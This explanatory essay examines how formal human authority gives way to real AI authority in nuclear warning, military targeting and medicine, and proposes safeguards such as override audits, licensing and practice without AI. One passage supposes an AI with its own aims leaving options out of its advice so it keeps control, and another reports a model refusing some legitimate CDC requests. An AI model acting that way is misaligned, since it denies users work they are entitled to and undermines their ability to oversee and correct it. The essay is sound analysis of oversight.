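The Lima statement rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it wouldn't stop a president from launching on a machine's advice. She would still be the human making the decision, even if she had two minutes and no way to check the advice. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could change how warning information is processed, verified and presented, so it could influence the decision before the president hears of an attack.

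Extreme accuracy wouldn't remove the problem. A warning system might detect every real attack and raise a false alarm on only one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. If the chance of a surprise attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, a million such days would bring about ten false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm would be real only 9 per cent of the time. If a severe crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 a day, the same alarm would be real 99 per cent of the time. How much the president should trust an alarm therefore depends heavily on how likely the enemy already was to attack, which satellites can't measure.

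In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five. He was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. An AI given the relevant knowledge about American strategy could make the same inference, so the incident doesn't prove that a human will always do better.

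But an AI's warning to hold back deserves more weight than its advice to attack, as with a commander's targets. A president with missiles on submarines can wait, because the missiles would probably survive a first strike and she could still retaliate. If the AI wrongly reports an attack and she follows its advice to strike back, she could start a war.

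## Who holds control once following the AI is routine?

A president with two minutes to act on a machine's warning may decide in name only. Long before modern AI, economists explained how this happens in ordinary organisations. The person with the right to decide tends to approve whatever a better-informed adviser proposes, and has less reason to check as the adviser improves. Much of the control then passes to whoever supplies the adviser, chooses its goals or punishes people for disagreeing with it.

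### Why the boss signs

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, imagine a boss and a subordinate choosing among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Some of the projects would be disastrous, so a boss who knows nothing won't pick one at random. If she has investigated, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate has investigated, she accepts his proposal, because anything she chose instead would probably be worse. She can still overrule him but has no reason to, so she has formal authority and he has real authority.

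This works only if the boss's and subordinate's interests overlap. Suppose the best project is worth 100 to the boss and the subordinate's favourite is worth 80 to her on average. If he always has a proposal ready, she can gain only 20 by investigating. If he has one only half the time, she can expect 40 without investigating, so she could gain 60. She therefore investigates less as he becomes better informed or his aims get closer to hers. But each time she approves his proposal without investigating, she gives up 20 on average and doesn't notice.

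Overload and urgency increase the subordinate's real authority. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside examiners who wait for a finished thesis before getting involved, and then usually have to accept it. The Israeli officer who reportedly dealt with dozens of targets a day, at 20 seconds each, was both overloaded and rushed.

A doctor deciding whether to check an AI's advice can do a similar calculation. A check is worth its cost only if

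chance of an error × chance of catching it × harm it would do > cost of the check

Suppose checking the AI's advice costs £30 of a doctor's time, the doctor catches half of the AI's errors, and the average error does £2,000 of harm. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, each check prevents £50 of harm on average (0.05 × 0.5 × £2,000).

| AI's accuracy | Average saving per check | Worth £30? |
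|---|---|---|
| 95% | £50 | Yes |
| 97% | £30 | Breaks even |
| 99% | £10 | No |
| 99.9% | £1 | No |

On these figures, a doctor who stops checking a 99 per cent accurate AI is using her time sensibly. She may also have reason to stop checking a less accurate one. If she is out of practice and catches only a quarter of the errors, checking the 95 per cent accurate AI saves £25, less than the check costs. If she still catches half but also wrongly rejects one in 100 of the AI's correct answers, and each wrong rejection does as much harm as an AI error, the £50 saving falls to £31. If the hospital won't let her override the AI, catching an error saves nothing.

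When a mistake can kill many people, checking the AI's advice is worthwhile even if it is rarely wrong. If an error did 1,000 times as much harm, a £30 check would still be worthwhile for an AI that made one mistake in 30,000 cases. Good advice therefore doesn't justify spending only 20 seconds reviewing an air strike.

The calculation also depends on knowing the AI's accuracy. Suppose the doctors stop checking when the AI is 99 per cent accurate, and then a new scanner lowers its accuracy to 90 per cent. Each check would now save £100, but if the hospital had relied on those checks to measure accuracy, nobody would know it had fallen. It therefore makes sense to keep checking some cases even when a typical check costs more than it saves.

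### Would a less accurate AI keep people alert?

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to an organisation that can give the final say to either an employee or an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best option some of the time. The employee can find options too, but this takes effort, and she puts in less if the AI will probably determine the outcome anyway. Athey and colleagues write that she may "fall asleep at the wheel".

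In the simplest version of the model, when the AI has the final say, the employee is as likely to have an answer ready as the AI is to fail to find one. Suppose her preferred option is worth 80 to the organisation and the best option is worth 100.

| AI finds the best option | Employee has an answer ready | Average value to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 80 |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 70 |
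| 75% of the time | 25% | 80 |
| 90% of the time | 10% | 91 |

An AI that succeeds half the time is worse than none, because it makes the employee idle when the organisation needs her. The organisation gains only if the AI succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time. If it can't get one that good, it may prefer a less reliable AI or give the employee the final say, since either encourages her to work harder. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which the organisation biases towards options the employee dislikes so that she will work to find a better one. If the AI is nearly perfect, though, the organisation should let it decide and keep improving it.

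Athey and colleagues do not test this theory on real workers. A doctor also cares about her patients, so her effort may fall less than the model predicts. However, the model is too optimistic in assuming that the AI makes no recommendation when it fails to find an answer, so everyone knows that they need the employee. Diagnostic software often gives a wrong answer without warning, which makes an inattentive doctor more dangerous. But a hospital would struggle to justify a deliberately worse AI to a patient whom a better one would have diagnosed correctly, especially if the hospital could have kept its doctors alert in other ways.

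### Goals, thresholds and penalties

When people approve nearly everything an AI recommends, whoever configures it can affect more cases than any one of the people approving its recommendations. Suppose software scores 10,000 patients for their risk of a stroke, and a hospital offers a drug to everyone above 10 per cent. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 8 per cent, which adds 400 patients. A doctor must still sign each prescription, but if doctors approve 95 per cent of the suggestions, the change leads to 380 more prescriptions. The person who made the change might sit on a hospital committee or work as an engineer at the supplier, and the doctors may not know about it.

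Whoever wrote the sepsis protocol at Hart's hospital had a similar influence, and so did the designers of the AI that recommended surgery for the 79-year-old. They all made their choices in advance, without meeting the patient.

A committee that has studied thousands of results may set a better threshold than 50 doctors each using their own. Patients can also challenge a published threshold more easily than a doctor's habit. Patients lose this advantage if the hospital or supplier keeps the threshold secret.

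Managers can also take control by making it risky for staff to override the AI, as naviHealth's managers reportedly did with a 1 per cent target. Courts may unintentionally have a similar effect if real jurors judge radiologists who reject a correct AI finding as harshly as mock jurors do.

### What can a supplier control after the sale?

The American government's dispute with Anthropic over Claude is partly about this question. From March 2025, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) used a version of Claude built for national security work. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, partly because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for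 autonomous warfare.

On 27 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's final refusal, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He then formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage. A department memo alleged that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this claim on 27 August. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department has deployed it. The company also cannot see what users ask the model. A new version can replace the old one only after the department and its cloud providers have tested it. Anthropic's two restrictions were only contract terms, which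 it had no technical means of enforcing. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, but said that the department could choose any supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for regarding continued use of Claude as a national-security risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the two rulings concern different laws, so one does not overturn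 the other. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

The government is right that a supplier can influence a model without an off switch. Anthropic decides how to train Claude, and the department's tests may not reveal all the effects of that training. But this is true of every company that trains an opaque model, including one that accepts "all lawful uses". Changing the contract removes a restriction on the buyer but doesn't help the buyer find out what is inside the model.

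Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises the California decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo, gave the courts some evidence for this view. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the two limits. If that is right, a company executive could have had a say in a military operation, but only if the operation crossed one of those limits.

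Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with the model can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This argument holds if other models are nearly as good and the buyer can switch quickly. But the department expected to rely on Anthropic for months, even though it called the company a security risk. It gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months.

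A hospital may be more exposed to its supplier than the Pentagon is, because its model may run on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can change or withdraw it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its disease experts' requests because of safeguards designed for the general public. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem, and the California court found no sign of malice.

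### An adviser with aims of its own

Software that reads scans has no aims in any ordinary sense, even if its designers gave it a badly chosen goal. A language model that carries out long tasks by itself could be different, because training can leave it with tendencies nobody intended. If such a system consistently favoured an outcome its users did not want, it would gain real authority as a well-informed subordinate does.

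Aghion and Tirole also show when a subordinate would rather keep his boss uninformed. If he helps her investigate, she is more likely to choose her own favourite option, which is worth, say, 60 per cent as much to him as his own favourite. He then gains by helping her if his chance of finding his favourite alone is below 60 per cent, and loses if it is above. So the more capable he is, the more reason he has not to help her. An AI whose aims differed from its users' would have the same incentive, and could act on it by leaving an option out of its advice.

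The AI's users might never find an obvious mistake. In the earlier example, the boss lost 20 each time she accepted a proposal worth 80, though every proposal was reasonable. A hospital that measured only how often its AI gave acceptable advice would miss this kind of loss, even if it affected thousands of patients.

### Blame without power

After people lose real authority to an automated system, the public or a court can still blame them for actions they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

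*Moral crumple zones*, a column from the Observer, applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber test car. The car was driving itself in Arizona in 2018 when it hit and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Police said she had been streaming a television programme on her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, and the model by Athey and colleagues predicts that attention will lapse in exactly that situation.

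We can judge whether blame is fair by asking whether a careful person with the same time, information and powers would have prevented the harm. By this test, a junior officer who saw only the old record of the Minab school might have been in a moral crumple zone, but the senior commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings were not.

The same test can help divide responsibility within an organisation. Aghion and Tirole report that legal specialists were increasingly willing to base liability on real authority as well as formal authority. On that view, directors should be more liable if they oversee fewer activities, because they have more time to supervise each one. Likewise, a doctor who has an hour to consider one recommendation should bear more responsibility than a doctor who has to clear 60 alerts in that hour. Most of the responsibility for the 60 alerts should fall on whoever decided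 that one doctor was enough to handle them.

### Could a whole society lose control this way?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI trying to seize power. Politicians might ask AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Elections would continue, but voters and politicians would have less and less influence over important decisions.

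The argument relies on incentives as well as bad habits among politicians. Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of America's national income for over a century, and workers spend them on things they want. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to listen to their citizens. Some governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes already show this pattern.

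Competition would make the change hard to resist. A company that kept people in charge might lose to a rival that did not, and a country might fear falling behind its enemies. Companies that profited from AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than today but no longer direct the economy or the state. In the worst outcome, people can't get food or energy because AI systems outbid them for land and electricity. Either outcome could happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

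*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, argues that this would leave a few people powerful rather than everyone powerless. Income that no longer went to workers would go to the owners of capital, who are human. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and are few enough to agree on a response. This argument assumes that the AIs serve their users. The notes include a guess that the disempowerment of all humans while AIs serve their users is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AIs that don't serve their users.

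That ratio is only a guess, but the objection is good, because Kulveit and colleagues say little about how the people at the top would lose their power. Still, it is little comfort to everyone else, since losing influence to a small group of owners could be almost as bad for a nurse or a voter as losing it to machines.

The notes also argue that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss. If AI is wiser and less selfish than people and serves their interests, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. This argument is strong for any single decision on which the AI is known to be better, but weaker for handing over everything, because people would then have fewer independent ways to check whether the AI still served them.

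Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, when history suggests that people would organise and fight back. The lawsuits over Claude and the nurses' union's campaign against hospital AI are early signs that he is right about conflict. It is less clear whether the opposition would win. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it would do little harm to an employer whose AI could do their jobs. Opponents would therefore have a better chance early on, which counts against the notes' suggestion that we can deal with these problems as they emerge.

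### Can people take the authority back?

Letting an AI decide is much less risky if people can change their minds. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which a boss lets a subordinate act without her approval but can step in later at a cost. Impeachment gives a legislature this kind of power over a president. Suppose stepping in costs the boss $50. She will put up with a decision that loses her $30 but reverse one that loses her $80. If stepping in costs $100, she will put up with both. She still has the formal right to intervene, but it no longer protects her from the larger loss.

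An AI system can become harder to give up without anyone deciding that it should. The staff who used to do the work retire or forget how to do it, and other suppliers go out of business. The Pentagon could plan to replace Claude within 180 days because other companies sold similar models. A hospital whose younger doctors had never read a scan without software would need years to train them. An army might still have people who could plan without AI, but not dare to rely on them if its enemy was using AI to plan faster.

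Taking away an AI's authority also doesn't undo what it has already done. A hospital that drops a faulty program can call patients back for another scan, but an army can't bring back the people its program has killed. A country that let a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself could cancel the arrangement beforehand, but it would be too late once a false alarm had triggered a launch.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that a whole society might find it too difficult or expensive to take control back from AI. Voters who had lost faith in an AI-run tax office could elect a party that promised to close it. To keep that promise, the new government would need officials who still knew how to collect taxes, and enough money to pay them until tax revenue came in.

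## What rules would let people use better advice and keep control?

Taking authority back from an AI is easier if people hand over only as much as they need to. Always following the AI and always leaving the decision to a human are both poor rules, because they don't account for how well each does the task. Dividing the work is the alternative with the best evidence. In a Swedish trial, radiologists found more breast cancers with 44 per cent less reading when AI decided which scans needed a second reader. The other rules have much less evidence, and only some of them would work in a war.

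### Deferring according to the record

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) propose that doctors match their response to an AI's measured performance, by deferring to it, scrutinising it or collaborating with it. The most useful measure for this purpose is how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the people who use it. Some of the systems described so far would call for different responses:

- **Defer.** When either the skin-disease program CORA or the doctor was right, but not both, it was CORA 78 per cent of the time. A doctor should adopt its answer unless she has a specific reason not to.
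- **Scrutinise.** When the Stockholm software flagged a bleed that the first reader had not seen, it was right in 30 to 49 per cent of cases. That is too low for deference but easily high enough for another look.
- **Collaborate.** In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctors and the AI did about equally well once they had compared their reasons, and the doctors gave fewer very poor answers.

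The pooled experiments support this approach, since adding a human lowered performance when the AI was better and raised it when the human was better. But a hospital needs figures from its own patients. Alon Bergman, a health economist, told Penn LDI that hospitals had learned from a widely used sepsis model not to rely on a vendor's results. Any of Lange's four conditions, such as a patient unlike those in the tests, would still be a reason to depart from the default.

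Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asks whether 95, 80 or 70 per cent accuracy is good enough for a sepsis algorithm. "We don't know the answer," he says in Tanner (2026), *States split on regulating AI in medicine*. No single figure could be right everywhere, because the accuracy needed depends on how well staff detect sepsis without the algorithm. One that catches 80 per cent of cases would help greatly on a ward where staff catch half of them, but it would be a poor replacement for staff who catch 90 per cent.

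An army could use the same rule for tasks with checkable answers, such as identifying vehicles. It has no comparable record of how well the software produces whole battle plans. A commander can scrutinise such a plan or work on it with the software, but she has no measured performance to justify deferring to it.

### Giving the AI its own cases

A hospital can also divide its cases between doctors and software in advance. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol favour giving AI the cases it handles reliably and leaving the rest to people.

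The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal screening or screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the others to one. About 90 per cent of scans therefore needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

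| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Finding more tumours at screening does not prove that women benefit, because some of those tumours might never have caused trouble. The second row matters because it covers cancers that appeared between screenings, which the programme failed to catch in time. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the 12 per cent fall in these cancers was not statistically significant. The trial does show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, and it saved radiologists a great deal of time.

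A radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, so the trial supports removing only the second reader from most scans. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 98 per cent as many cancers as two radiologists, with a plausible range from 93 to 104 per cent. Even there, radiologists met to discuss the scans that the AI flagged before any woman was recalled.

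If AI clears some scans with no human reader, nobody will notice its mistakes during routine work. Suppose it clears 50,000 scans and 10 of them contain a cancer. A hospital that re-reads a random 5 per cent of them will find 0.5 cancers on average, and most of the time it will find none. If the AI gets worse and misses 20, the same check will still find none 36 per cent of the time. The hospital would learn more by tracking which of the cleared women later develop cancer, but that can take two years.

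Armies can divide their work too, for example by letting software schedule fuel deliveries while people choose targets. Letting the software's own risk score sort the cases, as in MASAI, would be dangerous because an enemy, unlike a tumour, can learn what makes a convoy look routine. People should instead fix the categories in advance. For instance, a ship's defences might fire automatically at missiles over open sea, but never at anything that could be an airliner.

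### Licensing software as a practitioner

If AI is to treat some patients by itself, somebody has to decide which systems may do so. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, propose licensing them much as states license doctors. Emanuel later argued that human oversight will make care worse, and Wachter criticised him for it, so the proposal appeals to people who disagree about how far AI should replace doctors. Bergman described the steps to Penn LDI using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians:

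1. The AI scores at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the American medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams.
2. It treats a set number of patients in the clinic while clinicians review its cases, as they would for a doctor in training.
3. It receives a licence for particular tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.
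4. The licence lapses after a year or two unless the regulator renews it.

The exam is the weakest of these steps, because scores on general medical tests only moderately predict how safe a model's advice is. The supervised period should reveal more. Unlike a doctor, a model can also be replaced overnight by a supplier's update, so it would be safer to license one version and require at least a short supervised period for the next.

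Utah is testing a similar idea. In January 2026 the state agreed to let a chatbot from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. It can't start or change a treatment, and it can't renew controlled drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
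|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April, 11 of its 14 members called for its suspension, and the state refused, saying that doctors were still reviewing every case. In Perrone (2026), *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, the board's chair, Alan Smith, gives a good example of the risk. The list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. The chatbot has to ask about new conditions, but a patient may not know that he has an ulcer, and a doctor reviewing the chat wouldn't know either.

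Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. It referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor, who thought it was too cautious in 31 per cent of those cases. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months the state had received no reports of serious harm but had no robust evidence of benefit.

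These results are encouraging for a cautious start, but the phases are too short to rule out rare disasters. A common rule of thumb estimates the highest plausible rate by dividing three by the number of cases. If doctors find no dangerous renewal among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent. After 1,250 patients with none, it could still be 0.24 per cent, or 240 in every 100,000. Fierce Healthcare also reports that the company will sample only 10 per cent of cases in the second phase, which would be a much weaker check than the review of every case in the agreement. Utah has at least not hurried, since a practitioner was still authorising every request in November, according to Tanner. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that a separate scheme for first-time acne prescriptions, which the state authorised by October, also requires doctors to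 review every case.

It is less clear who would answer for a mistake. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic, but the state has promised not to discipline a doctor for relying on the AI if she is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. A prescription could then carry the name of a doctor who didn't make the decision and doesn't answer to the licensing authority for it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an approved tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

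Nonalgorithmic explains that under the Cicero Institute's model bill, a company would automatically receive a two-year provisional licence, based on its own sworn statement, if the state made no decision within 90 days. An understaffed regulator that missed the deadline could therefore let an untested system treat patients.

A military licence could cover one version of a program for one task in one region. The supervised period is the hard part to copy, because an army at peace can supervise the software only in exercises. The licence should lapse when the enemy changes tactics, which may be long before the renewal date.

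### Auditing the overrides

People who keep the right to overrule an AI can also be tested. Under an override audit, a doctor may overrule the AI whenever she likes, but she must record her reason, and the hospital later checks whether her decision or the AI's advice was right. On yes-or-no questions, her overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

A hypothetical doctor who overrides the AI once a week might be right in 13 of her first 20 overrides. That is weak evidence of good judgement, because someone deciding by coin toss would do at least as well 13 per cent of the time. If she were right in 65 of 100, the same success rate, luck would be a poor explanation, because a coin-tosser would do at least that well less than once in 500 tries.

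The number of overrides the hospital must audit depends on how good the doctor's overrides really are. The figures below assume that the hospital wants at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a doctor whose overrides are no better than chance, and an 80 per cent chance of recognising one whose overrides help.

| Share of her overrides that are right in the long run | Overrides needed | Time at one a week |
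|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 40 | 9 months |
| 60% | about 150 | 3 years |
| 55% | about 620 | 12 years |

The supplier will probably have replaced the AI well within three years, so the audit would compare the doctor with a program that no longer exists. Also, if a hospital audited 100 doctors who made their decisions by tossing a coin, it should expect about five to pass by chance. Rewarding or punishing individual doctors on these figures would therefore be unwise unless the results were extreme.

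Pooling overrides from many doctors works better. Fifty such doctors would produce 1,000 overrides in 20 weeks, enough to show whether overriding helps overall. Pooling also makes the recorded reasons useful. Suppose overrides are right 70 per cent of the time when the doctor cites a fact the AI lacked, and 35 per cent when she cites a general impression. The hospital could then ask for a second opinion only before overrides based on a general impression.

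Utah's pilot has produced something close to an audit. When a Doctronic doctor did not approve a renewal that the AI had recommended, a second doctor reviewed the case. These reviews raised the share of renewals approved by at least one doctor from 91 to 97 per cent, so the second doctor agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the cases reviewed. This is weak evidence that the first doctors were wrong, because they had asked for more information, such as a laboratory result, and the second doctors judged the case without it. The published figures also don't include any second review of renewals that the first doctor approved, so they can't reveal mistakes that both the doctor and the AI made.

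A better audit would include some cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed, and its reviewers would not know which answer came from the doctor and which from the AI. It would have to count harm as well as errors. Otherwise the doctor who orders 132 scans to find four bleeds would fail, even though she was right to order them. If doctors had to give reasons for a random sample of agreements as well as for every override, they would be less tempted to agree just to avoid paperwork.

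Few commanders will ever overrule an AI's plan 150 times, and if they decide not to attack a building, nobody may find out what was in it. Analysts who identify objects in images make far more decisions, so an army could pool their overrides. It could also run exercises with planted schools and clinics, where it knows the right answers.

### Second opinions that don't share mistakes

A hospital could require a second opinion before anyone acts on a disputed or dangerous recommendation. The second adviser might be another AI, which is cheap and quick but much less helpful if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

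Suppose three models each answer 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a hospital adopts the majority's answer. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99.3 per cent of the time. Now suppose the models were trained on much the same data, so that all three get the same 4 per cent of cases wrong, and their other mistakes are independent. Each model is still 95 per cent accurate, but the majority is right only 96 per cent of the time.

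Shared mistakes also make agreement between models misleading. A unanimous answer from three models would be wrong about once in 6,900 cases if their mistakes were independent, but with the shared mistakes it is wrong about once in 24. A doctor who sees all three agree may feel almost certain when she should be only slightly more confident than after hearing from one.

The hospital can test for this by giving the second model the cases that the first got wrong. If the second is independent and 95 per cent accurate, it will fail on about 5 per cent of them. In the example with shared mistakes, it fails on 80 per cent. Testing the combination also matters because models that do well separately can do badly together. *Beyond autonomy* cites a Stanford study in which assembling a system from the best individual AI agents reduced its diagnostic accuracy from 77.4 to 67.7 per cent, though those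 agents were working together rather than checking one another.

Hiding advisers' opinions from one another until each has given their own helps to keep those opinions independent. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI served as a third reader, and the radiologists gave their results before seeing the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readers did better than the usual two. An adviser who sees another's opinion first may copy it, as the AI often did in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

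For a commander, new information is usually more useful than another model. Ten programs using the same old record of the Minab site could all have mistaken the school for part of a naval base. A fresh photograph might have revealed the error. An enemy's decoy may also fool every model that relies on cameras without fooling a radar or a scout. When there is no time to get a second source, the commander can still apply a default she chose earlier, such as holding fire if the two opinions differ.

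### Practising without the AI

Overrides, second opinions and shutdowns all depend on people who can still do the work. Even Emanuel accepts this for emergencies, telling Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors who don't rely solely on AI when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers offline. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania also points to the risk of "never-skilling", in which young clinicians never learn the skills.

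Doctors can practise without the AI on old scans with known answers. Switching the AI off for some current patients would also give doctors practice, but those patients would be exposed to more mistakes. If a doctor is right 85 per cent of the time and the AI 95 per cent, having her work alone on 50 of every 1,000 cases would cause about five extra mistakes. Old scans also give the hospital an up-to-date measure of her unaided accuracy, which it needs to decide when she should defer.

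Another method is for the doctor to record her own answer before she sees the AI's. Every patient still benefits from the AI, and mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had worked this way. However, this method takes longer, and a doctor who knows that the AI's answer is coming may not try very hard. Neither method fully replaces practice at manual skills, such as steering a camera through the bowel. It isn't clear how much practice any of these skills needs, so a hospital should test its doctors regularly instead of assuming that a fixed number of hours is enough.

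This rule carries over to command more easily than the others. Armies already spend much of their time on exercises, and an enemy has good reason to jam or hack the software. If a headquarters has never planned an attack with its network down, its supplier will know that it can't safely threaten to switch off the software.

### Setting the goal and leaving the means to the AI

Commanders have long told subordinates what to achieve and what not to do, and left them to work out how. A president, commander or patient could do the same with an AI, choosing the goal, setting limits and keeping the power to stop it, but accepting its judgement on how to reach the goal.

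With insulin, for example, a doctor can set the blood sugar target and the highest safe dose, and let software adjust the dose within those limits. The trial of a voice-based AI for insulin suggests that this can work well, and the doctor can step in before much goes wrong.

Means are harder to separate from goals when the means kill people. Suppose a commander asks for the fastest way to take a bridge, and the AI's plan takes six hours but goes through a town. If she never mentioned the town, the AI may have ignored the danger to its residents. She could then ask for the fastest plan that avoids the town. If that takes nine hours, she can decide whether sparing the town is worth a three-hour delay without understanding how the software found either route. Comparing options this way would also help the 79-year-old considering surgery, who could learn how many months of life he would give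 up for a better chance of staying independent.

She won't think of every limit, and an AI with aims of its own could obey all of them and still leave out the option she would have liked best. So this rule works only alongside some of the others, such as an independent adviser who looks for missing options. Making permission expire also helps. An order to attack a column of tanks could lapse after 15 minutes, or as soon as the tanks scatter, unless she renews it.

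Limits tend to loosen once a system is in use. Doctronic plans to add drugs to its list, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the system approved every request where doctors had found it too cautious, the share it renews would rise from 72 to about 81 per cent. That may well be good for patients, but the state should decide, and it has said that it isn't in a rush.

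Utah can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason. For now it can use that right in practice, because patients can go back to getting renewals from their doctors. If the pilot succeeded and clinics stopped handling renewals, the state would still have the right, but using it could leave thousands of people without medicine. Keeping control would then mean paying some clinics to keep handling renewals, even though the AI does it more cheaply.
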